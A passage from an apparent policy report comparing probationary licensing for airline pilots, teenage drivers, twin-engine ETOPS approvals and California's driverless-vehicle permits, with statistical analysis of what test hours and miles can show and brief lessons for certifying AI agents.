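Both sides have money at stake. Fewer eligible pilots means higher pay for union members. Starting pay for regional first officers was about $21 per flight hour in 2009 and $90 under new contracts at two airlines in 2022. Regional airlines want a larger and cheaper supply of recruits, and the American Action Forum's author discloses work with one of them, Mesa Airlines. Higher pay might improve safety, though. The Air Current points out that pilots who are easy to replace may hesitate to raise safety concerns,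 and that badly paid pilots may not be able to afford a sick day or a proper place to sleep.

The rule remains in force. In December 2025 the head of the FAA, Bryan Bedford, who used to run Republic Airways, told a Senate committee that he supported it, together with structured training. Some airlines have looked for other ways around the pilot shortage. Perkinson reports that SkyWest won approval in 2025 for a subsidiary that flies 30-seat jets under the rules for commuter airlines, which the union regards as a way to sidestep the requirement. The Regional Airline Association is also backing a bill to expand federal aid for pilot training, according to Halldale's *Bill Aims to Close Pilot Training Gap*, which could make training easier to afford without changing the minimum.

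### Tests and time in the rest of the licensing system

The 1,500 hours are one step in a sequence that relies much more on tests of what pilots can do.

| Stage | Test of performance | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|
| First solo flight | Written test and the instructor's judgement | None |
| Commercial certificate with instrument rating | Written tests and check flights | About 250 hours in total, or 190 at some schools |
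| Airline transport pilot certificate | Written test and check flight | 1,500 hours, or 750 to 1,250 with credit, and a 40-hour course |
| Type rating, a qualification for one aircraft type | Check of normal and emergency procedures, usually in a simulator | No set total of flight hours |
| Supervised airline flights | Approval by a supervising captain | Normally 25 hours |
| Recurrent checks | Further tests in a simulator and on airline flights | Repeated at set intervals |
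| Promotion to captain | Training and checks in the captain's role | 1,000 hours of airline flying |

US rules set no minimum number of hours before a student pilot's first solo flight, so the instructor judges when the student is ready. The instructor trains the student in a list of manoeuvres, then gives written permission to fly one model of aircraft solo for 90 days. The student may not carry passengers, and the instructor can add other limits, such as on wind or distance. These restrictions loosen as the student passes further tests.

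New airline first officers start in the classroom, then move to simulators, where they practise normal flying and emergencies and later fly complete trips as part of a crew. An examiner can simulate an engine failure just after take-off and repeat it a few minutes later, whereas a pilot might never face that failure in a whole career of real flying. This tests abilities that a pilot may never need in 1,500 uneventful hours, but, like debug testing of software, it doesn't measure how often the pilot would make a mistake in ordinary service.

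The most direct response to the Colgan crash was probably a change to training. The FAA's *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013) added stall recovery to airline training programmes, put more emphasis on flying by hand and monitoring, and required airlines to give remedial training. The FAA's Advanced Qualification Program also lets airlines replace fixed training hours with proof of proficiency.

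Simulator tests can cover only a small sample of possible emergencies. A few good results are weaker evidence about a learned policy than about a person, so a test of an AI agent would need many more variations of each emergency, such as the same engine failure in different weather.

After the simulator stage, pilots fly passengers under supervision, which is the part of the system that best fits the definition of probation. The usual minimum is only 25 hours, one-sixtieth of the standard 1,500 for the certificate. Pilots in the 2018 study averaged 38 hours, though much of the excess was due to scheduling. Such a short period is easier to defend because pilots have already passed the simulator tests and will not fly alone afterwards. A first officer flies beside a captain for at least another 1,000 airline hours, or an accepted equivalent, before taking command.

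Results at this stage provide weak evidence for relying on tests rather than flight hours. In the 2018 study, Smith and colleagues found no significant relationship between total flight hours and unusually long supervision. Pilots who had failed more check flights earlier in their careers tended to need more supervision, although past failures explained less than 1% of the variation.

Pilots must pass recurrent checks for as long as they fly for an airline, and a pilot who fails one can't fly passengers again until they retrain and pass. In the 2015 study, 8% of the pilots who had completed their training later failed part of a recurrent check or needed extra recurrent training. Repeated failures can still go unnoticed if each one ends with a successful retest, or if a pilot moves to an airline that never sees the earlier results. After the Colgan crash, Congress ordered a national database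 of pilots' training records and required airlines to evaluate those records before letting a new pilot fly.

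## Young drivers and graduated licences

Licensing rules for teenage drivers changed state by state, unlike the 1,500-hour rule, which took effect for every US airline at once and left researchers no airlines without the rule to compare. From 1996 to 2007, 43 American states introduced graduated licences, each with its own mixture of waiting periods, practice hours and restrictions. These differences let researchers estimate the effect of each rule.

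A graduated licence puts new drivers through two probationary stages before they get a full licence. In the first, they may drive only with a licensed adult in the car. In the second, they may drive alone within a restricted operating envelope, which usually excludes driving late at night or with several young passengers, because both raise a teenager's risk of crashing. Moving to the next stage depends partly on tests, but also on age and time spent in the current stage.

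### Fatal crashes among 16-year-olds

*Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers* (Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling, 2011) reviewed 34 studies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Australia. Crash rates fell in every place studied. In the five studies that measured all crashes by 16-year-olds per head of population, the median fall in the first year was 15.5% (range 8% to 27%). For crashes causing injury, the median was 21% (range 2% to 46%). Russell and colleagues consider the usual study design weak because it compares whole populations, often with little information about how strictly the law was enforced.

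Two larger comparisons of US states focus on fatal crashes. *Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers* (McCartt, Teoh and colleagues, 2010) used quarterly counts from 1996 to 2007, with drivers aged 30 to 59 as a control for changes that affected everyone. Fatal crash rates among 15- to 17-year-olds were 30% lower under laws rated "good" than under laws rated "poor".

*National Study of Teen Driver Licensing Systems* (Masten, 2011) used data going back to 1986 to include many years before the reforms. The analysis adjusted for each state's trend, unemployment, fuel use, other traffic laws and adult crash rates. Programmes that restricted both night driving and passengers were associated with 26% fewer fatal crashes per head among 16-year-olds (95% confidence interval 16% to 35%). Among 17-year-olds the rate was 9% lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

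Before adjustment, the fatal crash rate for all drivers aged 16 to 19 was 37% lower under the stronger programmes than with no graduated rules. The adjusted difference was 3%, because most of the raw gap came from other differences between states and periods.

Both comparisons count crashes per teenager, not per mile driven, so the reductions include crashes avoided because fewer 16-year-olds were driving. Those avoided crashes save lives, but the reductions don't show that the teenagers who did drive drove any better.

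### Which rules made a difference

The two comparisons of states also estimated the effect of each rule separately.

| Rule | Masten: fatal crashes at 16 and 17 | McCartt and colleagues: fatal crashes at 15 to 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Night limit | 19% lower at 16 if the limit starts by 10 p.m.; no clear effect at 17 or for later limits | Larger reductions with stronger limits |
| Passenger limit | 15% lower with at most one teenage passenger for six months or more; no clear effect of a complete ban | Larger reductions with a limit of none or one than with a looser limit or none at all |
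| Minimum learner period | 9% lower with 5 to 6 months, 21% lower with 9 to 12 months | No effect after allowing for later licensing |
| Required practice hours | No reduction at any level; 14% higher with 40 hours | No independent effect |

Masten suggests that teenagers may be more likely to ignore a complete ban on passengers than a limit of one, so a ban may not work better. Passenger limits could also reduce fatal crashes without preventing any collisions, because fewer people in the car could die.

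The disagreement over the learner period is harder to resolve. Masten found the effect only after adjusting for differences and trends between states, which may be why earlier comparisons missed it. But even if the 21% figure is right, it doesn't show that a longer learner period produces better drivers. A teenager who must hold a learner's permit for most of a year drives beside an adult for much of that year, and has fewer crashes for that reason alone. If the extra months also taught lasting skills, fatal crashes should fall at later ages too. In Masten's estimates they were 15% lower at 18 and 7% higher at 19, and either figure could be due to chance. *Factors Influencing Learner Permit Duration* also reports that a longer permit period did not lead to more practice.

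### Required hours and actual practice

The 14% increase probably reflects some unmeasured difference between states, since 40 hours of required practice is unlikely to cause crashes. Masten's own checks show that such errors occur. Among drivers aged 40 to 59, a requirement of 25 to 35 hours was associated with a statistically significant 4% higher fatal crash rate. Rules for learners could hardly have caused this, because only 3% of adults' fatal crashes involve a driver aged 16 or 17. Errors of this size would make a small benefit from required hours difficult to detect.

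In *The role of supervised driving requirements in graduated driver licensing programs*, Foss, Masten and colleagues (2012) looked at crashes in a few states that had raised their required hours of supervised driving, and interviewed parents in five states. The UNC Highway Safety Research Center, which carried out the work, concluded that requiring a fixed amount of driving had not produced the intended result.

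One likely reason is that many families don't do the hours. Virginia requires 45 hours of supervised practice, including 10 at night. Researchers there put cameras and sensors in the cars of 82 teenagers and recorded them from the learner stage into solo driving. According to the National Academies' *Outcomes of Variability in Teen Driving Experience and Exposure* (2025), the half who practised less averaged only 17 hours, including 1.9 at night. The other half averaged 52.7 hours, but only 7.4 at night. Some may have practised in cars without cameras, but the gap is large. A licensing office can enforce a waiting period by refusing to issue a licence early, but it mostly has to take a family's word for the hours.

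The failure of the requirement is therefore little evidence about whether practice itself works. The half of teenagers who practised more had 30% fewer crashes and near-crashes, according to Virginia Tech's *New study* (2025). The National Academies call this the first analysis to link more supervised practice with a lower rate of such events in solo driving. The link is weak evidence that practice was the cause, because families chose how much to practise, and the teenagers who practised more also drove more once licensed, which could itself lower their rate per hour. The difference was also much clearer for girls than for boys.

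*Learner Driver Experience and Teenagers' Crash Risk* (Ehsani, Gershon and colleagues, 2020), an earlier analysis of the same 82 teenagers, left out near-crashes and minor bumps. An extra 38 hours of practice was associated with 23% fewer crashes in the first solo year, but the confidence interval ran from 41% fewer to 1% more. Regular practice was more clearly associated with safety than total hours were. Teenagers who made more mistakes in their first ten hours crashed less later, perhaps because they learned from those mistakes while an adult was there to help.

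American requirements may be too low. Ehsani and colleagues cite a Swedish study in which learners who averaged 120 hours of practice went on to have 46% fewer crashes than those who averaged about 50. That study relied on drivers' memories, and people who practise for 120 hours may be more careful to begin with. Queensland, in Australia, has required 100 hours since 2007, but *Associations between graduated driver licensing and road trauma reductions* (Senserrick, Boufous and colleagues, 2018) explains that the same reform also limited passengers at night, powerful cars and phones, so any change in crashes can't be credited to the hours alone. *Learning to Drive Safely* (Simons-Morton and Ehsani, 2016) found no evidence base for choosing either 50 or 100 hours.

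A randomised trial would avoid the problem of families choosing for themselves. *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training* describes a planned trial in Pennsylvania that will assign 999 learners to professional lessons, online training in spotting hazards or a control course, then follow them for six months after licensing. The trial will test training rather than required hours, but it should give better evidence than any comparison of states.

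### When the supervisor leaves

Learners have few crashes while an adult sits beside them. In a study that recorded 90 Virginia teenagers, their rate of crashes and near-crashes as learners was not clearly different from that of experienced adults. Safety+Health's *Teen drivers' crash risk spikes after learner's permit period ends* reports that their rate was eight times higher in the first three months of driving alone than in the last three months of supervision.

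The increase is smaller when only crashes are counted. The figures from Ehsani and colleagues work out to 9 crashes in about 113,000 miles of supervised driving and 49 in about 380,000 miles of solo driving, or roughly 8 and 13 per 100,000 miles. The solo rate is an average over a whole year, so it hides any peak at the start, and nine crashes are too few to give a precise supervised rate.

The teenagers almost certainly did not become less skilled on the day they got their licences. Masten describes the supervising adult as a "co-driver", who also discourages impulsive behaviour. A learner's good record, like that of a supervised reactor controller, therefore partly reflects the supervisor's work. Solo driving is also a different task. Pnina Gershon, who led the study of the 90 teenagers, said in NICHD's *Teen crash risk highest during first three months after getting driver's license* that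 teenagers cannot learn some skills until they are on their own.

After licensing, crash rates fall rapidly for about six months and then more slowly, according to Simons-Morton and Ehsani. Day, Thompson and colleagues (2018) interviewed new drivers during this period for *Why do drivers become safer over the first three months of driving?* and identified changes in skill and thrill-seeking as possible reasons. However, NICHD reported no decline in crashes and near-crashes over the first solo year in the study of 90 teenagers. With so few drivers, the study could easily have missed a real decline, so the larger crash records are probably the better guide. Based on those records, restrictions seem to do most good in the first six months of solo driving.

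### More crashes at 18

The main objection to graduated licences is that they may postpone crashes instead of preventing them. In Masten's analysis, the stronger programmes were associated with 12% more fatal crashes among 18-year-olds. Across all graduated programmes from 1996 to 2007, Masten estimated 1,780 fewer fatal crash involvements at ages 16 and 17 and 1,343 more at 18 and 19. The increase offset three-quarters of the reduction, leaving a net reduction of 437 over twelve years. For the stronger programmes, the net change across all four ages was a 3% fall, with a confidence interval from an 8% fall to a 3% rise, which is compatible with no overall benefit.

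Masten replies that even a delay is good for the younger teenagers. A more important reply is that teenagers in most states can avoid the rules by waiting until 18, when the rules end. According to an estimate in Safe Home Alabama's summary of *Examining the Safety Implications of Later Licensure*, about a third of new young drivers don't get a solo licence until 18 or later. If the extra crashes at 18 involve people who skipped the programme, they are an argument for extending it.

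Some evidence fits this explanation. In *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*, Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2022) followed 136,643 new drivers under rules that required training and a graduated licence only for applicants under 18. They found that 37.5% of applicants aged 18 failed the licensing examination, compared with 21.6% of those aged 16. Drivers licensed at 18 also had the highest crash rates of all those licensed before 25. But people who wait until 18 may differ in other ways, such as having less access to a car. Masten could not test whether the rules made teenagers wait, because national licence counts are unreliable. Alternatively, some 18-year-olds may have gone through the programme but driven less at 16 and 17 because of it, and so had less experience.

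New Jersey applies graduated rules to older beginners as well as young ones. According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, people there who got their licence between 18 and 20 crashed about as often in their first year as those who got it at 17, and substantially more often than people their own age who had started earlier. Much of the risk therefore comes from inexperience, and starting later postpones it. Age matters too, since the foundation reports that beginners aged 25 or over had early crash rates more than 50% lower than those who started at 17. Foss, Masten and Martell (2014) conclude that it is still unclear what extending the rules to older beginners would achieve.

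### What carries over to machines

The night limit is the easiest rule to apply to AI agents. A teenager who stays home after 10 p.m. can't crash on the road after that time, whether or not they are learning anything, and the same is true of a self-driving car. Restricting the conditions in which a system operates reduces harm from the first day, though it also means some trips aren't made.

Lifting a teenager's night-driving limit after a year has some justification even without night practice, because a 17-year-old has a year more of experience and maturity. A controller whose software stays fixed does not improve over that year, so time alone is no reason to promote it. New drivers also improve rapidly in their first six months of driving alone, but a controller will not do the same unless the company keeps updating its software.

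The effects of supervising a teenage driver carry over partly to self-driving cars. A teenager might drive more cautiously with a parent watching, while being watched would not normally change how a car's software drives. But a safety driver, a person in the car who takes over when needed, prevents crashes just as a parent does, as long as the safety driver is paying attention.

Required practice hours might work better for machines than they have for teenagers. A vehicle can automatically log how long it has driven at night, in rain or on unfamiliar roads, so a regulator could require a minimum in each condition and check it without relying on anyone's word. The regulator would still need evidence for the minimums it chose.

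## Twin-engine airliners over oceans

The FAA let twin-engine airliners fly farther from the nearest usable airport as airlines' records showed that the engines rarely stopped in flight. The limits were therefore relaxed because of a measured failure rate, whereas limits on teenage drivers ease mostly with age and time. The industry calls the FAA's rules ETOPS, originally short for extended range operation with two-engine airplanes. They express distance as diversion time, the minutes an aircraft would need to reach an airport on one engine in still air.

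### The risk of losing both engines

A twin-engine airliner can fly and land safely on one engine. The danger over an ocean is that the second engine also stops before the aircraft reaches an airport.

Suppose each engine shuts down in flight 0.05 times per 1,000 hours, or once in 20,000 hours. An aircraft with two such engines has a shutdown about once in 10,000 flight hours. If that happens two hours from an airport, the other engine has a 2 in 20,000, or 1 in 10,000, chance of stopping on the way there. Multiplying the two rates gives one double failure per 100 million flight hours. This matches the limit for double failures from independent causes in the first ETOPS guidance, the FAA's *Extended Range Operation with Two-Engine Airplanes* (1985).

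The risk of a double engine failure per flight hour is 2r²t, where r is the hourly shutdown rate of one engine and t is the diversion time in hours. Doubling the diversion time doubles the risk, but halving the shutdown rate cuts it to a quarter. With a diversion time of three hours and a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours, the formula gives one double failure per 417 million hours. This overstates the risk for most of a flight because the formula uses the diversion time from the point farthest from an airport.

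Multiplying the two chances is valid only if the engines fail independently. If one shutdown in 1,000 had a cause that also stopped the other engine, the aircraft in the example would suffer an extra double failure every 10 million hours, ten times the calculated rate. The FAA's proposed rule *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003) describes such shared causes as the biggest threat on long flights. An Eastern Airlines jet nearly lost all its engines after mechanics wrongly installed the devices that detect metal chips in engine oil. An Air Canada Boeing 767 and an Air Transat Airbus A330 ran out of fuel and landed without power. A lower shutdown rate would not have prevented any of these incidents.

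### From 60 minutes to 180

In 1936 the American rule required landing fields every 100 miles along an airliner's route. Later, twin-engine airliners had to stay within 60 minutes of an airport unless the FAA gave special permission. That limit dated from the time of piston engines, which were much less reliable than jets. The FAA first extended it in 1977, to 75 minutes in the Caribbean. It allowed 120 minutes in 1985, after airlines pressed for routes from the United States to Europe, and 180 minutes at the end of 1988. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), which turned its earlier guidance into regulations, describes the requirements for each step.

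| Maximum diversion time | In-flight shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Experience of the world fleet | Experience of the airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | No set rate | No ETOPS minimum | No ETOPS minimum |
| 120 minutes | About 0.05 (from 1988) | 250,000 engine-hours | 12 months with that combination of aircraft and engine |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 250,000 engine-hours, normally including a year of 120-minute flights | 12 more months, flying at up to 120 minutes |

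The "world fleet" is every aircraft with the same combination of airframe and engine, whether or not it flies over oceans. If its shutdown rate was between 0.02 and 0.05, the manufacturer could get approval for 120 minutes but had to list repairs that would bring the rate down to 0.02.

For the first approvals, between 1985 and 1988, FAA specialists reviewed each significant engine failure, required a remedy for its cause, and judged whether the engines could meet the limit on double failures. The FAA calls this the "fix all problems" approach. These approvals did not depend on a fixed shutdown rate. When the FAA later added the numerical rates, it kept the approach, so an aircraft needed both a low enough shutdown rate and a remedy for each known problem.

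A fleet of 34 twins flying ten hours a day accumulates about 250,000 engine-hours in a year. The FAA chose this figure because it is normally enough to reveal trends and significant problems, and it could accept fewer hours if there was other good evidence. But 250,000 hours is too few to measure the shutdown rate precisely. Engines that exactly met the standard of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours would average five shutdowns in that time, and a record of five shutdowns has a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.042, twice the standard. The year of 120-minute flights therefore helped by adding to the record before the aircraft flew any farther from an airport.

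The FAA's current regulations still include the 250,000 hours and the 0.05 rate. Since 2007 they have also allowed diversion times beyond 180 minutes if the shutdown rate is no more than 0.01. The FAA says that at that rate a typical airliner has two shutdowns in its life, and that independent failures of both engines are so unlikely that other hazards matter more, such as a cargo fire that outlasts the aircraft's supply of extinguishing agent.

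### Why the airline needed approval too

The same engine can be less reliable at an airline that maintains it badly, so the FAA approved the aircraft's design first and then each airline that wanted to fly it on these routes. The FAA's 1985 guidance asked airlines to track oil consumption and engine condition, and not to send an aircraft back over the ocean after an engine shutdown until they had dealt with the cause. An airline also had to make a test flight with FAA staff watching. On that flight, or earlier in a simulator, its crew had to cope with losing an engine and with another serious failure, such as the loss of all electrical power from the engines.

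Maintenance also affects whether the engines fail independently. A mechanic who makes the same mistake on both engines can disable both on one flight, so ETOPS procedures restrict one person from working on both at the same time.

The airline's year of experience was thus partly a test of its organisation. According to the Flight Safety Foundation (2007), an airline could get FAA approval in six months instead by showing that it had sound processes and was committed to them.

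### How approval could be lost

Approval lasts only while the record stays good. The FAA monitors the world fleet's engine shutdown rate over the previous 12 months. If the rate exceeds the limit, the FAA asks the manufacturers what they are doing about it, and it can order repairs or withdraw approval from the aircraft type. If several shutdowns have a common cause or reveal a problem in how an airline operates, the FAA can also shorten that airline's permitted diversion time or revoke the airline's approval.

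A high shutdown rate alone does not lead to demotion, because one shutdown can greatly raise a small fleet's rate. In the FAA's example, an airline with ten twins accumulates 73,000 engine-hours a year, so a single shutdown gives it a rate of 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours and keeps it above the 0.01 limit for a full year. An airline with 100 of the same aircraft can have seven shutdowns and remain below the limit. Manufacturers and airlines worried that regulators would punish small airlines for bad luck, and the FAA promised to look at causes before acting. The FAA can also act after a single serious event, even if the airline's rate is well within the limit.

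### The Boeing 777: approval before service

Boeing wanted airlines to be able to fly its new 777 on 180-minute routes from the first day. The ordinary process would have required 250,000 engine-hours and normally a year of 120-minute flights first. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (1994) replaced that record with five kinds of evidence:

- Boeing had to design the engines and their systems to avoid shutdowns. Earlier rules had required only that the aircraft could fly safely after one.
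- It had to list the problems that had caused shutdowns and diversions on its earlier aircraft, and show how the new design prevented them.
- One engine of each type had to run through the equivalent of 3,000 flights. For each engine type, an aircraft also had to make 1,000 flights that imitated airline service, at least half of them with a heavily used engine installed.
- Failures during the flight tests had to be similar in type and frequency to those of aircraft already approved for 180 minutes.
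- Boeing had to report and fix problems found in testing, and keep tracking new ones for at least the first 250,000 engine-hours of airline service. During that time a test engine had to stay ahead of the most heavily used engines in the fleet, so that wear would appear in the test first.

The last requirement meant that much of the old probation period still took place, but with passengers already flying the long routes.

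Two of the seven parties that commented on the plan opposed 180-minute approval without service experience. One of them wanted to start the 777 at 120 minutes and require 20,000 engine-hours before 180 minutes, or 50,000 if the engines used new technology. A third party objected that no completely new aircraft and engine had ever been reliable enough when they entered service, and that no test programme could show statistically that failure rates were low enough.

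The FAA accepted the statistical point. Even if the 1,000 flights had averaged two hours each, they would have provided only 4,000 engine-hours. Under the zero-failure bound, 4,000 hours without a shutdown would rule out only rates above 0.75 per 1,000 hours, nearly forty times the limit. The FAA argued instead from experience that aircraft with few design problems in testing generally had few in service. It also cited the Airbus A320, whose shutdown rate was 0.14 per 1,000 hours four months after it entered service and took another year to fall to 0.02. The A320 had only two shutdowns in its first two years, so the early rate reflected how little it had flown. This is a fair answer to the claim that the A320 began badly, but two shutdowns on one aircraft type are little evidence about the next type.

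The FAA's case for the engine test is also weakened by its use of data from whole fleets to predict what a test of one engine would reveal. On earlier aircraft, 99% of the problems that caused shutdowns had appeared within 3,000 flights, and the FAA concluded that its tests would reveal virtually all potential causes. But if a fault stops one engine in fifty during its first 3,000 flights, a test of a single engine has a 98% chance of finishing without that shutdown. Inspectors might still find signs of the fault when they take the engine apart.

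The FAA approved the first version of the 777 for 180 minutes on 30 May 1995, and United Airlines put it into service between London and Washington on 7 June. European regulators were preparing to allow only 120 minutes, FlightGlobal reported.

Some of the engines developed problems in service. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2003), which reviewed the tests eight years later, concluded that a more thorough inspection of the dismantled test engines could have revealed most of the early kinds of engine failure. Inspectors had seen some of the warning signs but classed them as minor deviations, and the same conditions later caused shutdowns or diversions. The flight tests also matched the intended use poorly, because only 91 of the 1,000 flights lasted two hours or more. Short flights are less likely to reveal faults that develop during long, cold cruising, such as trapped water freezing. For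 later versions of the 777, the FAA proposed a compulsory full inspection of the test engine and a flight programme built around long flights and diversions.

The FAA kept the method despite these early failures. Its 2007 regulations offer all manufacturers a similar route to approval without service experience. They also allow a mixed option, in which 15,000 engine-hours in service can replace the flight demonstration but not the other requirements. AIN's *Boeing To Offer up to 330-Minute ETOPS on 777* (2011) reports that the FAA approved several versions of the 777 for up to 330 minutes in 2011, by which time Boeing's twins had made more than seven million ETOPS flights.

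Shutdown rates across the industry fell to 0.01 or lower, half the lowest rate the FAA had once thought possible. The FAA gives ETOPS much of the credit, because manufacturers had to keep fixing problems to stay within the limits. Engines would probably have improved somewhat anyway, and the figure does not separate the 777 from other aircraft.

### Why counting shutdowns worked

Engine shutdowns are rare on any one aircraft but common enough to count across a fleet. According to Defense Daily, a rate of 0.01 per 1,000 engine hours means one shutdown in about 6,200 eight-hour flights, or roughly one a week when airlines make 1,000 ETOPS flights a day. Failures of both engines are far too rare to measure this way. Showing directly that they happen no more than once in 100 million flight hours would take 300 million hours without one, about 2,400 times as much flying as the FAA required of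 the world fleet.

The FAA could rely on the shorter record because a simple formula relates the rate at which one engine fails to the rate at which both fail. There is no similar formula for estimating road deaths from hard braking. The engine formula also wouldn't work for two computers running the same learned policy, because they share the same faults.

Regulators and airlines also had to agree on what counted as a shutdown. The FAA decided to count brief shutdowns even if the pilot restarted the engine and it then ran normally, though some had argued against this. It excluded automatic restarts that needed no action from the crew. It also excluded cases where an engine kept running but did not produce the thrust the pilot wanted, although these can be dangerous too. The 1985 guidance had asked for separate reports of lost thrust, so specialists could still study such cases.

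The count covered every airline's flights with the aircraft, including short flights over land. This gave the FAA many more events to study. It probably also made the estimate cautious, because the FAA reports that engines shut down at 6 to 16 times the average rate during take-off and least often during cruise.

For each shutdown, the FAA asked for the engine's serial number and modification history, the symptoms, the phase of flight, the weather and the cause. Engineers could then change a part or a maintenance procedure throughout the fleet. A similar record would be harder to compile for a learned policy, because a company may be able to retrain the policy to stop making a mistake without finding out what caused it.

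## California's permits for driverless vehicles

California's limits on self-driving vehicles depend on how far a company has tested them and on whether the state accepts the company's written argument that they are safe. The state sets no maximum crash rate, whereas the FAA based its limits on twin-engine airliners on how often engines had failed.

California's legislature authorised rules on self-driving vehicles in 2012. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has taken an incremental approach since 2014, according to its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025). The current rules date from 28 April 2026. Article 3.7, in the DMV's *Order to Adopt*, covers testing, and Article 3.8, in a companion order, covers deployment.

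The biggest change in 2026 was allowing heavy trucks. Earlier rules had barred self-driving vehicles with a weight rating of 10,001 pounds or more. Mishra (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill in 2023 to keep heavy driverless trucks off the state's roads, and the department then began working on rules to allow them.

### From a safety driver to commercial service

Before testing its vehicles on public roads, a company must test them in controlled conditions that match, as closely as practicable, each set of conditions in which they are meant to operate. It must also show that it can pay $5 million in damages. The first permit then lets it test on any public road in California with a safety driver.

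A second permit lets the company remove the safety driver, but only within stated operating limits. Members of the public may ride during testing if they pay nothing. The third permit, for deployment, lets the company run a commercial service or sell the vehicles, though it may need other permits too.

| Vehicle | Miles with a safety driver before driverless testing | Driverless miles before driverless deployment | Miles with a safety driver before changing a driverless testing permit |
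|---|---|---|---|
| Light vehicle | 50,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Low-speed vehicle (top speed above 20 and up to 25 mph) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Heavy truck | 500,000 | 500,000 | 250,000 |

A company therefore needs a million test miles before it deploys driverless trucks, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. It may drive up to 400,000 of the first 500,000 miles in other states. The deployment rules appear to allow another 400,000 out-of-state miles for the 500,000 driverless miles, so the company might need only 200,000 miles in California. The out-of-state conditions must be the same as, or comparable to, those planned for California. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that "comparable" means similar in features such as road type, speed, climate, signs and lane markings.

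The miles must cover the whole operating envelope, but neither article sets a minimum for driving at night, in rain or on any particular kind of road. A company could therefore meet the total with very little driving in the hardest conditions. The articles also don't require the same software to have driven all the miles, so a company can count miles driven by versions it has since replaced.

### What 50,000 miles can show

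If human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, a system exactly as safe would average 0.19 in 50,000 miles and have an 83% chance of having none. A system with ten times that crash rate would average 1.9 and still have about a 15% chance of having none. The source of the 3.77 figure is explained in the section on Waymo.

The same calculation for each of the mileage minimums gives these results:

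| Test miles | Average injury crashes at the human rate | Chance of none if the system is ten times worse | 95% confidence bound after no injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 69% | 80 times the human rate |
| 25,000 | 0.09 | 39% | 32 times |
| 50,000 | 0.19 | 15% | 16 times |
| 250,000 | 0.94 | Less than 0.01% | 3.2 times |
| 500,000 | 1.9 | Practically zero | 1.6 times |

The last two rows, for trucks, are only a rough guide because the benchmark is not specific to heavy trucks or the roads they use. But they show that the truck minimums could at least expose a system that is much worse than a human driver. A light vehicle would need to drive about 800,000 miles without an injury crash to support the claim that it is no worse than the benchmark.

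The first 50,000 miles are weaker evidence than the table suggests, because safety drivers prevent some crashes. The next 50,000 are more informative because the vehicles have no safety driver. Remote staff may advise these vehicles, but deployed vehicles may get the same help, so it doesn't make the test unrepresentative as a safety driver does.

The minimum makes more sense as a way to find common faults. A fault that appears once in 10,000 miles has a better than 99% chance of appearing during 50,000 miles, compared with 5% for a fault that appears once in a million miles. Companies may also drive much farther than the minimum before they apply, so the minimum probably matters most for newcomers with small fleets.

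Neither article sets a maximum crash rate. To approve deployment, the department must be satisfied that the system does not pose "an unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". It sees the company's crash reports from the previous year, along with reports of hard braking and system failures. But a company could still get a permit after an injury crash during testing, or be refused one without having had any.

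A fixed limit on injury crashes would not have helped much at 50,000 miles. If the department had required no injury crashes, it would have rejected 17% of systems that matched human drivers and accepted 15% of those that were ten times worse. A limit would have been more useful for trucks. Over 500,000 miles, using the same benchmark, a system that matched human drivers would average about two injury crashes, and one that was ten times worse would average 19. The department could have set a limit between those numbers and rarely made either mistake.

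### The safety case

The mileage minimums show so little about rare crashes that the department has to rely heavily on the company's safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument starts with a broad claim, such as that a car poses no unreasonable risk on San Jose's streets by day. The company then divides this into narrower claims that it can support separately. For example, it might claim that the car stops safely if a camera fails, and support this with tests in which engineers disconnected cameras.

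California requires companies to describe their evidence on five subjects:

- functional safety, which concerns what happens when a part fails
- safety of the intended function, which concerns hazards that arise even when every part works as designed, such as a camera dazzled by low sun
- AI safety, which covers risks particular to machine learning
- cybersecurity
- operational safety, which concerns how the company runs its vehicles

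The description must also cover 14 core elements, where they apply. These include likely hazards, testing methods, vehicle maintenance and incident investigations. For remote assistance, the company must give the average and maximum communication delay between the vehicle and remote staff.

The California DMV doesn't prescribe a standard for the argument because, it says, no single standard covers automated driving systems. Companies must say which standards and methods they used and how their evidence supports the argument. They don't have to submit all the evidence, which the department says can be "highly technical and voluminous". The department may ask outside experts to help with the review.

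A safety case can include evidence that a count of miles leaves out, such as simulations of rare events or proof that a safety layer works. As the earlier section on statistics showed, strong evidence of this kind can greatly reduce the number of failure-free miles needed to support a claim. But the company writes the argument and chooses the evidence, so a hazard it overlooks may be missing from both the argument and the tests.

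The rules also make it hard for outsiders to judge how demanding the review is. In 2025 the California DMV said that it would evaluate the "completeness" of the safety case and that its approach preserved "the self-certification model", but a safety case can be complete and still be wrong. Companies may also remove confidential business information from the public version.

The 2025 proposal would have required safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to the claims in the safety case. The adopted definition does not mention them. This seems a loss, because indicators can show that a claim is false before anyone is hurt. For example, if a company claims that its cars give cyclists enough room, a count of close passes could prove it wrong.

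### Which changes need approval

A company with a driverless testing permit must apply to modify it before making any of seven changes:

1. Changing the level of automation
2. Driving on a new type of road
3. Raising the maximum speed by more than 15 miles per hour
4. Driving in a new area
5. Changing the days or hours of operation
6. Removing or changing a restriction on the conditions in which the vehicle operates, such as a ban on driving in fog
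7. Adding a make or model of vehicle

Deployment permits have almost the same list. To change a deployment permit, a company must submit an updated safety case and have driven at least 25,000 test miles, or 250,000 for heavy trucks, with or without a safety driver. For a driverless testing permit, the miles must be with a safety driver. The California DMV says a company must demonstrate its vehicles this way before it may test them without a driver in the expanded conditions. In effect, a company that wants to expand goes through a shorter probation for the new conditions.

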